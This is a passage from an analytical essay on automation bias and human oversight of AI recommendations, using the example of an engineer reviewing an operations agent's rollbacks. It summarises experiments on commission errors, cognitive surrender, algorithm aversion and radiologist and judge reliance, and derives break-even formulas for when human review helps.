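|---|---|
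| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was actually much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed that he had opened both. The one student who knew about the contradiction could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. By comparison, only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall everything they had checked.

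Students answered the questionnaire moments after the decision, but it still tested their memory. The three students might have read the nitrogen flow correctly and then remembered it as the value that matched their decision. Students who caught the error also had a reason to remember a surprising reading. Professionals may misremember too. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, airline pilots flying simulated flights tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Whether an engineer fails to take in the information or misremembers it afterwards, she could sincerely report that she had checked the logs and found nothing wrong.

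The two experiments together produced 29 commission errors. In 13 cases the student had skipped a necessary reading, and in the other 16 the student had opened them all. Only one error clearly came from a student who knew that the evidence contradicted the aid, though the first experiment had no questionnaire and could have missed others. Students therefore seem to have rarely discounted the evidence deliberately in this task. Easier access to the evidence would address only about half of the errors, because in the rest the student had already opened it. Similarly, the engineer can glance at a breakdown by bank beside the approve button and still not notice that four of the five banks are fine.

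### What a single failure changes

The second experiment also measured what happens after people see an aid fail. Students who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start were much less likely to follow the one at the end:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
| Had seen the aid fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

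The difference between the totals is statistically significant, although it rests on only 11 errors. The number of correct diagnoses had no detectable effect. This is surprising if people become steadily more careless the longer an aid works well, but two hours is a short time for that to happen.

The students' trust dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly, over roughly 20 correct diagnoses, but they checked carefully throughout. Those who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the whole session, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Surveying engineers about their trust in the agent would therefore be a poor way to measure how carefully they check it.

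The experimenters had warned every student that the aid could be wrong, but seeing it make a mistake had an effect that the warning alone did not. Similarly, an engineer who has approved a bad rollback may check the logs for months afterwards.

### When skipping a check makes sense

Most of these researchers treat an unchecked recommendation as a lapse, but checking takes time, and a reasonable person does not verify everything. Let *r* be the agent's reliability, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that a check catches, *L* the loss from following a wrong one, and *c* the verification cost. If the engineer approves without checking, her expected loss is (1 − *r*) × *L*. If she checks, she pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors she misses, for a total of *c* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is cheaper when

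(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time and a five-minute check catches 80% of its errors. The check then catches an error in 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8% of cases, so it saves time on average only if an error takes more than 5 ÷ 0.008 = 625 minutes to fix. If the shop's staff need ten hours (600 minutes) to sort out a wrong rollback, the engineer should approve the agent's recommendation without checking. She will occasionally approve an error that the check would have caught, and an investigator who sees only that case will think she was careless.

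The answer changes quickly with reliability and with the length of the check. The table gives the smallest loss that justifies a check, again assuming that it catches 80% of errors:

| Reliability | Five-minute check | Thirty-second check |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 625 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 94% | 104 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 31 minutes | 3 minutes |

A sensible engineer would therefore check selectively. An agent that is right 99% of the time overall might be right only 80% of the time about a repair it has never proposed before. Spending five minutes checking that repair is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than about half an hour. The table also gives designers a reason to put the key evidence beside the recommendation, because cutting the check to 30 seconds makes it worthwhile for losses a tenth as large.

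Checks can also do harm, because the engineer may reject a correct recommendation. If she rejects a share *f* of the correct ones, and each wrong rejection wastes *M* minutes, the right-hand side becomes *c* + *r* × *f* × *M*. If she rejects 2% of them and each wrong rejection wastes 30 minutes, the threshold in the first example rises from 625 minutes to about 700.

Some of the evidence fits this account. In Manzey's first experiment, students skipped more of the necessary readings when checking took more effort. They opened 97.6% of them when a fault took two readings to verify, 93.1% when it took three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch the result. Students whose aid would carry out the repair were the most likely to skip those interventions.

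In the study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers also tried to make some pilots more accountable than others, and this had no significant effect. The more conscientious pilots may have felt more accountable to begin with.

Other findings are harder to explain as sensible ways to save effort. The 11 students who opened every necessary reading had already made the effort to check, but it didn't help them. Their failure lay in *d*, the chance of noticing an error after looking, which people may badly overestimate when deciding how carefully to work. Skitka's students believed that nearly one direction in five was wrong, and they could check the directions against instruments on the same screen. But they also had to track a moving target and had little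 to lose by pressing the wrong button, so it is unclear whether they checked too little by their own standards.

The formula also assumes that the engineer knows the agent's reliability. An agent that is right 97% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of getting 50 recommendations in a row right, so such a run cannot reliably distinguish it from one that is right 99% of the time. Yet at 97%, a five-minute check is worthwhile if an error would lose more than 208 minutes, whereas at 99% the threshold is 625 minutes. If she stops checking, she learns only about the errors that lead to complaints or outages.

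The engineer also has a conflict of interest, because she spends the five minutes checking while customers suffer most of the loss from a double charge. If a wrong rollback takes an hour of her time and 20 hours of everyone else's, skipping the check is reasonable for her but bad for the shop. Better access to the evidence would help by shortening the check, and so would giving her time to do it.

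### Advice from language models

A language model can give untrained users advice on almost anything, in fluent prose and with reasons. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that researchers established the older findings under different conditions. They consider it an open question whether those effects persist, grow or change.

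The largest experiments so far on people accepting wrong machine advice are by Shaw and Nave, two researchers at the Wharton School. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, their January 2026 preprint, proposes the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses the AI as an aid but keeps reasoning.

Their participants answered seven questions from a test in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short and confident explanation.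 In the first experiment 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant right | 71.0% |
| Assistant wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the assistant on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the assistant also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

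The 79.8% figure overstates how often the assistant caused mistakes, because some people who "followed" its wrong answers would have given them anyway. Those were the answers people tend to think of by themselves, and people working alone were wrong more than half the time. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. People consulted the assistant on about 53% of these questions, so the fall amounts to roughly 27 percentage points on the questions where they used it. That is still a large effect, though smaller than the gain from the assistant's right answers.

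The results do not show that people stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender whenever someone consulted the assistant and followed its wrong answer. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, people did this in 73.2% of the cases where they consulted the assistant and it was wrong. That measure would include people who worked through the explanation and found it convincing, as well as people who just copied the answer. The experiments kept no record like Manzey's of what people examined and could recall, so there is no way to separate the two groups. Shaw and Nave regard surrender as a broader disposition than automation bias, but they measured something close to a commission error.

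Their other two experiments are more informative about causes. In the second, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Time pressure made people less accurate with and without the assistant, but it did not reliably change how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. It did make rejecting wrong advice less likely to lead to the right answer. In the analysis of all three experiments, people under time pressure overrode a wrong assistant and answered correctly on only 6.2% of occasions, and overrode it but still answered wrongly on 13.8%. An engineer who suspects that a rollback is wrong faces a similar problem if she has two minutes to find the real cause.

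In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly, and learned after every question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong machine answers they consulted, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. The group also accepted more of the right machine answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right from wrong answers rather than more suspicious of all answers.

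This fits the rational account, since people check more when accuracy earns them money and when they can see how often the assistant fails. But the experiment combined the money with the feedback, so it does not show which of them worked. Even with both, when people asked the assistant for an answer and got a wrong one, they followed it more than half the time. An engineer overseeing an agent rarely gets such good feedback. She may never learn that a change she approved was a mistake, and if she does, it is almost never within seconds.

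Sometimes the right response to a recommendation is to admit uncertainty and call a colleague. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice makes people less willing to admit uncertainty, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. If the same holds for overseers, a wrong recommendation could lead them to approve confidently when they would otherwise have said "I'm not sure what this is".

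Wrong machine advice can mislead professionals as well as online participants solving puzzles. Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that wrong recommendations from a decision-support system made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the system. The radiologists could check the advice against the whole image, but a mammogram is harder to read than a nitrogen gauge and leaves more room for doubt. A language model that argues for its diagnosis in words may influence doctors more than this system did, or it may give them more statements to check. To help settle which effect is larger, randomised trials could give some clinicians wrong advice from such a model, without telling them it is wrong, and record what they examine.

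### Rejecting advice that is right

People also ignore machine advice they should follow. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for a tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make a mistake, even when the algorithm would still be the better choice. But in 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Shaw and Nave describe this work as finding the preference in structured tasks.

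Over-reliance and under-reliance on machine advice are not fixed human traits, and both can appear in the same experiment. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants without a time limit followed 74.6% of the wrong answers they asked for and only 80.3% of the right ones. They over-relied and under-relied because they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Making them more cautious would have lowered both figures.

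Of the 485 people in that experiment, 170 consulted the assistant once or never, and they trusted AI less than the others did. Without a time limit, they did no worse than regular users. They got 51.5% of the questions right, while regular users averaged about 50% (80.0% when the assistant was right and 20.4% when it was wrong). If the assistant had usually been right, the people who rarely consulted it would have got fewer answers right than regular users.

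In both algorithm aversion and Manzey's second experiment, people see the machine make a mistake and trust it less. But after the early failure, Manzey's students kept using the aid and checked it more thoroughly, so they were protected from its next error and still benefited from its help. They could do this because the readings let them check each diagnosis quickly and conclusively. People who trust a machine less but have nothing to check its advice against can only follow it or ignore it.

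After her first bad rollback, the engineer can keep using the agent and check more carefully before approving if she can see at a glance which banks are affected and which release each server is running. If checking takes half an hour of searching through logs, she may start ignoring the agent, as on-call staff commonly do with an alarm that has given false alerts, even on the night when release 48 really is to blame.

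## When a person with a recommendation decides better

An engineer who follows some bad advice and rejects some good advice may still do better with an agent's recommendations than without them. Suppose she picks the right remedy in 80 of 100 incidents on her own, the agent picks it in 90, and she picks it in 86 when she sees the agent's recommendation first. The agent has made the engineer better, and the engineer has made the agent worse. People who sell such agents can quote the first result and people who distrust oversight can quote the second, so it helps to keep the comparisons apart:

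| Engineer with advice, compared with | Difference | What the shop can decide from it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer alone | +6 | Whether to give her the agent's advice |
| The agent alone | −4 | Whether to have her review the agent |
| The better of the two | −4 | Whether combining them beats choosing one |

Researchers call it augmentation when a person and a machine together do better than the person alone, and synergy when they do better than either one alone. Augmentation is the relevant test if a law or a company rule forbids the agent to act alone. But with 50 agents running, nobody will do all the work by hand, so the shop mainly needs to know whether the engineer and the agents together do better than the agents alone.

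### The break-even point

Whether advice helps a person depends on how often it is right and on what she does with it. Let *r* be the reliability of the advice, *s* the share of cases with right advice in which she decides correctly, and *d* the detection rate, counting an error as caught only if she then decides correctly. Her accuracy with advice is

*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *d*

Now take the same cases without advice. Let *h*₁ be her accuracy on those where the machine would have been right, and *h*₂ her accuracy on those where it would have been wrong. Her accuracy alone is

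*r* × *h*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *h*₂

Advice therefore helps when

*r* × (*s* − *h*₁) > (1 − *r*) × (*h*₂ − *d*)

The left side is what she gains from right advice, and the right side is what she loses to wrong advice. The two are equal when

*r* = (*h*₂ − *d*) ÷ [(*s* − *h*₁) + (*h*₂ − *d*)]

The space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives rough values for all four accuracies. When the aid was right, students using it diagnosed about 100% of faults correctly, compared with 91% without it. On the fault it got wrong, at most 50% of students shown recommended actions made the correct diagnosis, compared with 93% of those without the aid. Right advice therefore raised accuracy by 9 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 43, so one wrong diagnosis cancelled the benefit of almost five right ones. At these values, an aid breaks even when it is right about 83% of the time (0.43 ÷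 0.52). The aid in the experiment was well above that level, with 18 of 19 faults diagnosed correctly.

Errors may do more harm when the agent is wrong than in other cases. For example, a wrong rollback that charges customers twice is worse than a slow repair. If such errors do ten times as much harm, the loss on the right-hand side rises from 0.43 to 4.3, and break-even rises to 4.3 ÷ 4.39, or about 98%. An agent that is right 95% of the time would then help the engineer make more correct decisions but leave the shop worse off.

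The same calculation gives very different answers for two other experiments, the artillery task by Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues and the reasoning puzzles that Shaw and Nave gave to online participants:

| Task | Gain from right advice (points) | Loss from wrong advice (points) | Break-even reliability | Break-even if the loss counts tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space capsule | 9 | 43 | 83% | 98% |
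| Artillery | 10.6 | 14.4 | 58% | 93% |
| Puzzles | 25.2 | 14.3 | 36% | 85% |

People solving the puzzles alone got fewer than half of them right, so good advice could help them a lot and bad advice could do little harm. The students in the capsule task had trained for hours and rarely needed help. A poor agent can therefore help a novice but harm an expert. Practice may explain some of the gain in the artillery task.

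The capsule figures are also uncertain. With 14 students in a group and one wrong diagnosis per student, the true detection rate behind the measured 50% could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 77%. That alone puts break-even between 64% and 89%. The unaided accuracy is uncertain too. The group that later received recommendations diagnosed 81% of faults correctly before it had the aid, compared with 87% for the group that never had one. If the first group would have stayed at 81% without the aid, break-even falls to about 69%. The calculation also leaves out time, and the aid made students faster.

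The detection rate may depend on reliability. An engineer who sees a wrong recommendation once a month may be less likely to catch it than one who sees three a day. Manzey's second experiment found no sign of this after 20 correct diagnoses, but an agent can be right thousands of times in a row. Suppose the shop improves its agent from 95% to 98.5% reliability and the engineer's detection rate drops from 50% to 20%. With tenfold costs, break-even moves from 98% to nearly 99%, so the better agent, at 98.5%, still falls short.

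### Better than the machine alone

An agent without an overseer is right with frequency *r*. The engineer improves on it when *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *d* is greater than *r*, which simplifies to

(1 − *r*) × *d* > *r* × (1 − *s*)

To do better than the agent alone, the engineer has to correct wrong recommendations more often than she overrides right ones. The capsule students overrode almost no right ones, so every error they caught was a gain. Few overseers are likely to be that accurate. If the engineer decides correctly on 98% of right recommendations instead of 100%, and the other capsule figures stay the same, she and the agent together do better than either alone only when the agent's reliability is between 86% and about 96%. Below that range she does better unaided, and above it the agent does better alone.

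That upper limit counts all errors equally. The engineer who catches two of six wrong rollbacks and delays five correct ones lowers the number of correct decisions from 94 to 91, but she still saves the shop $30,000 because a wrong rollback costs ten times as much as delaying a correct one.

### What experiments found before generative AI

Most experiments on decision aids don't measure how well the machine performs alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Hardly any of the systems were the conversational kind now in common use.

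To pool results from such different tasks, the meta-analysis used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.64, for example, means that the average person with AI did about as well as someone at the 74th percentile of people without AI.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
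| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose among a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Approving a rollback is a decision, so an overseer's work is the less promising kind of task. The gain for creation tasks is estimated from only 34 results and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

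The strongest pattern is in the last two rows, where people who were better than the AI gained from its advice, and people who were worse did less well with it than the AI did alone. In one experiment, the same kind of participant worked on several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. On hotel reviews, some of them fake, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement, but a difference between tasks cannot establish the reason.

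The analysis makes combinations of a person and an AI look a little worse on average than they should, because it compares them with whichever of the two scored higher, and luck tends to raise the higher score. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average was positive, but they produced only four results, so this could easily be chance.

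The experiments also varied greatly, and despite the average, many combinations of a person and an AI did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that most of the experiments measured simple accuracy, while in radiology or bail decisions a person may be worth including if she prevents a few very serious errors.

### What has changed with generative AI

Newer models have not removed the gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with a set of studies that barely overlaps with the earlier one. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding the experiments that fit the overall pattern worst shrinks the second figure to −0.20, but it stays clearly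 negative.

The first figure rests on 451 experiments and the second on only 54, because most researchers still do not test the AI by itself. A company reading this literature will therefore find plenty of evidence on whether its staff benefit from AI, but much less on whether they do better with AI than the AI does alone.

Some details differ from the earlier results. People gained much more from AI that was better than they were, mostly in decision tasks, but there was no such large gain when the person was the stronger partner. In those cases, comparing the combination with the person alone also compares it with the better of the two, so this weakens the most hopeful finding of the 2024 review. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. People also gained more when the AI explained itself, which made no significant difference in the 2024 review.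 Paid online workers gained less than other participants. All these comparisons are exploratory, because the features overlap from study to study and nobody has corrected for the number of tests.

AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it rechecked. Some errors may still remain. Smaller experiments also reported suspiciously large benefits over people working alone. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models that are no longer the best available, and a stronger model raises the standard that a person with AI has to beat.

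There is less evidence on doctors who use language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Doctors with a model scored about five percentage points higher on combined measures of diagnosis and treatment than those without. But that average comes from two studies, and Wang and colleagues would expect the effect in a new setting to fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. The models saved no time overall. In the studies that also tested the model alone, doctors with the model did not always beat it.

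### Radiologists who lost the benefit

Radiology is a hard test of oversight because radiologists are highly trained and the AI is good. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays from 324 patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray. Other times they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, or both. The AI was an image classifier trained on more than 200,000 X-rays, with no access to the histories. It gave a diagnosis but never suggested a treatment.

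Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the standard. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition is rated more likely to have it than a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined each radiologist's own estimate with the AI's scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates added information that the AI's lacked.

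When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but on average came no closer to the specialists' view. They also took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average deviation from the specialists' view by 4%.

The average stayed flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and did worse when its estimate was near the middle of the range. They also improved when they had been unsure, and did worse when they had been confident that a condition was absent. More information would never make people do worse on average if they combined it correctly.

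Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses by two mistakes. A correct way to combine the evidence starts from the radiologist's own odds that a condition is present and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the AI would give this estimate if the condition were present and if it were absent:

new odds = own odds × (likelihood ratio)^*w*

A person who gives the AI its proper weight has *w* = 1. The radiologists behaved as if *w* were below 1, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also used the wrong ratio, because they treated the AI as an independent second opinion. The AI uses the same X-ray as the radiologist, so part of its estimate repeats what she has already seen, and the ratio should include only the new information.

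Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of a condition at 60%, which is odds of 1.5. The AI flags the same X-ray, and its estimate is three times as common among patients with the condition as among those without. If she treats the estimate as independent evidence, her odds rise to 4.5, or 82%. But suppose the AI's estimate was based mostly on the same shadow, and that among patients with such a shadow, the estimate is only 1.2 times as common in those with the condition as in those without. Her odds should then be 1.8, or 64%. Even if she underweights the AI's estimate, with *w* = 0.5, her odds rise to about 2.6, or 72%, which is still too high.

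If radiologists only gave the AI's information too little weight, they would still be better off than without it. Counting the same evidence twice can make them worse off. The engineer can make this mistake whenever the agent attributes the errors to release 48 because they began soon after it was installed. She had already noticed the timing, so the agent's agreement makes her more confident even though it gives her no new evidence.

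The AI never recommended an action, so withholding recommendations would not have prevented the problem. The researchers instead propose dividing the patients between the AI and radiologists. Weighing accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time, they find that either the AI or a radiologist should decide most cases alone, and that a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate should decide only a few. That last group would be much larger if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The shop could similarly let its agent handle incidents where its confidence is high and pass the others to the engineer with the logs but without its guess. This works only if the agent's confidence tracks its accuracy, which the shop would have to test first. Some actions are also too risky to leave to any agent.

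The researchers tried to rule out simpler explanations. Participants saw 50 worked examples of the AI's output beforehand, and few thought it inaccurate. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays in hospital. Still, the classifier dates from 2019 and gave only a number for each condition. Radiologists might use a newer system differently, particularly one that pointed to what it had found.

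### Judges who went back to their old habits

An experiment can show how people use advice over a few sessions, but a court can use the same tool for years. Kentucky gives judges a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. A statistical formula produces the score, and judges are free to ignore it. Many hope such tools will let courts release more people without increasing crime. But Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found virtually no evidence on how the tools affected incarceration, crime or racial disparities in practice, because researchers had mostly studied what ought to happen.

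A study of Kentucky found that risk scores changed judges' decisions at first, especially for defendants with low or moderate scores, according to The Intercept (2020). Judges then drifted back to their earlier practice, and by the start of 2016 more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. Nobody supervised how judges used the scores, and there was no penalty for ignoring them. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who compared Kentucky with Virginia, conclude that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

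This is under-reliance, or at least disuse, and it developed over years. A one-month trial of the operations agent could miss a similar change, whether engineers stopped checking the agent's advice or stopped reading it.

Judges who depart from a score might be using information the formula lacks, such as an unrecorded fact about the defendant, or they might be acting on prejudice. Albright found that decision-makers differed in how closely they followed algorithmic bail recommendations. Where the algorithm recommended leniency, the gap between Black and white defendants' rates of lenient bail grew, even among defendants with identical risk scores. Following the recommendation uniformly would have avoided this added disparity. Anyone who defends human decisions because people have information that a formula lacks has to show that people use that information well.

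It is hard to tell whether the judges' departures were good ones, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, and nobody learns what he would have done if released. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Agarwal and colleagues avoided it by using specialists' opinions of every X-ray. The shop has the same problem when the engineer rejects a rollback, because she does not find out whether it would have worked unless someone later tries it on a copy of the system.

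### What an overseer has to add

A person can improve on a machine only in cases where the two would disagree. Suppose each incident has two possible answers, the engineer and the agent are each right in 90 of 100 incidents, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 81 incidents and both are wrong in one. They disagree in the other 18, and each is right in nine of those. If she could always tell which of them was right, together they would get 99 right. If she settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, they would get 90, the same as the agent alone. She therefore improves on the agent only if she can tell when to overrule it more reliably than a coin toss.

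The task becomes harder as the agent pulls ahead:

| Right when working alone | Both right | Only the agent right | Only the engineer right | Disagreements she must settle correctly to beat the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 90, agent 90 | 81 | 9 | 9 | More than 50% |
| Engineer 80, agent 95 | 76 | 19 | 4 | More than 83% |

In the second row, she has to defer to the agent nearly every time and still identify the four cases in which it is wrong. The participants in the hotel review study fell short of this. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they disagreed with it on about 48% of the reviews, and their final accuracy of 69% implies that they resolved about 60% of those disagreements correctly. They would have resolved 69% of them correctly by following the AI every time.

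The best reason to expect an overseer to decide better than the AI is that she has information it lacks. An engineer who remembers that a bank's certificate was due for renewal can see why the agent went wrong. Similarly, a radiologist may read in a patient's history that he has no persistent cough. This makes cancer a more likely explanation for a shadow that would normally suggest pneumonia, but an AI given only the X-ray doesn't have that history.

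This advantage can disappear once the shop connects the agent to its list of certificates. The engineer's memory then adds little, and her review may start to do more harm than good even if the approval screen stays the same. Connecting the agent to the list may also be cheaper than paying her to remember it. Hospitals find it harder to supply the missing information, partly because privacy rules make it difficult to assemble patients' histories for training.

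A person who has no more information than the agent can still help if she makes different errors and can recognise the agent's mistakes. An agent might mistake coincidence for cause where an experienced engineer would look for a second explanation. But a second AI system with different weaknesses might also catch that mistake, and could read every log. The engineer would then have to improve on the two systems together. If she learned to diagnose failures from the agent's own reports, or looks only at the evidence it selected, her errors are likely to resemble the agent's, and she will approve most of its mistakes.

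The shop can check for this before it assigns anyone to review. It could give engineers a set of past incidents with known causes, hide the agent's answers, and count how often an engineer is right where the agent is wrong. Suppose the agent fails on 40 of the incidents. If the engineers solve only three of those, they can add little to that kind of decision. If they solve 30, they can add a lot, and the shop can then measure how many of the 30 they still get right after reading the agent's recommendation.

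## Whether changes to the interface reduce over-reliance

Suppose the shop's engineers can solve 30 of the 40 past incidents that the agent got wrong, but only 15 after reading its recommendations. They know enough to solve 15 more of these incidents than they do, but the agent's answers mislead them. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing what people see alongside the advice, when they see it, and what they must do before accepting it. Most of the tests predate current language models and used simple classifiers or scripted answers, so they are better evidence of how people respond to advice than of how any product now on sale performs.

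### Better judgement or general distrust

A red warning above every recommendation would probably reduce over-reliance, but only by making the engineer more suspicious of right and wrong rollbacks alike. A better remedy would help her tell them apart. Psychologists measure this ability with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right recommendations accepted) − z(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

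Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often has a d′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious she is. Three imaginary screens show why over-reliance alone is a poor measure:

| Screen | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | d′ |
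|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 60% | 1.4 |
| With a red warning | 80% | 29% | 1.4 |
| With better evidence | 95% | 29% | 2.2 |

The warning halves over-reliance without making the engineer better at spotting errors. If 94 of 100 rollbacks are right, she stops about two more of the six wrong ones and delays 14 more of the right ones. At $20,000 for a wrong rollback and $2,000 for a delayed right one, the warning saves about $37,000 and costs $28,000. General distrust can therefore save money when errors are expensive, but if a wrong rollback cost $10,000, the shop would lose money. With better evidence, the shop gets the same saving without the delays.

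In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback led to a real improvement. People accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones, which raised d′, by this formula, from about 0.3 to 1.2. Researchers in this field seldom report d′, but their accuracy figures often allow a rough estimate.

### Explanations

An explanation should help people judge advice by letting them look for flaws in the reasoning. In most of the early studies that seemed to confirm this, the AI was far better at the task than the participants, who could improve just by agreeing with it more often. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's explained advice, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

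Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Some people saw its answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer. On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% correct alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with an explanation as well. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

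The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. They had become more willing to agree with the AI, but not clearly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes. Clearer writing doesn't seem to solve the problem either, since explanations written by one of the researchers did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews.

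Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022) suspected that explanations fail to reduce over-reliance when checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. They asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, that route passed through a wall.

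In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In 50-by-50 mazes, which take a long time to solve, it reduced over-reliance and raised overall accuracy. The accuracy result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that people got better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. The AI was usually right, so if people had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected many correct exits.

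The form of the explanation also affected over-reliance. When the researchers gave the route as a written list ("left, up, right"), over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation, although the list contained the same information as the highlighted route. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may be a little higher.

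The mazes make checking look easier than it often is. The researchers made sure every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, but an agent that wrongly blames release 48 may describe the timing accurately and never mention the bank. The blue route is also an odd model for oversight, because software that can tell when a route crosses a wall could reject the route without asking anyone. If the shop can detect an error automatically, it should block the action rather than highlight the error and rely on the engineer to notice it.

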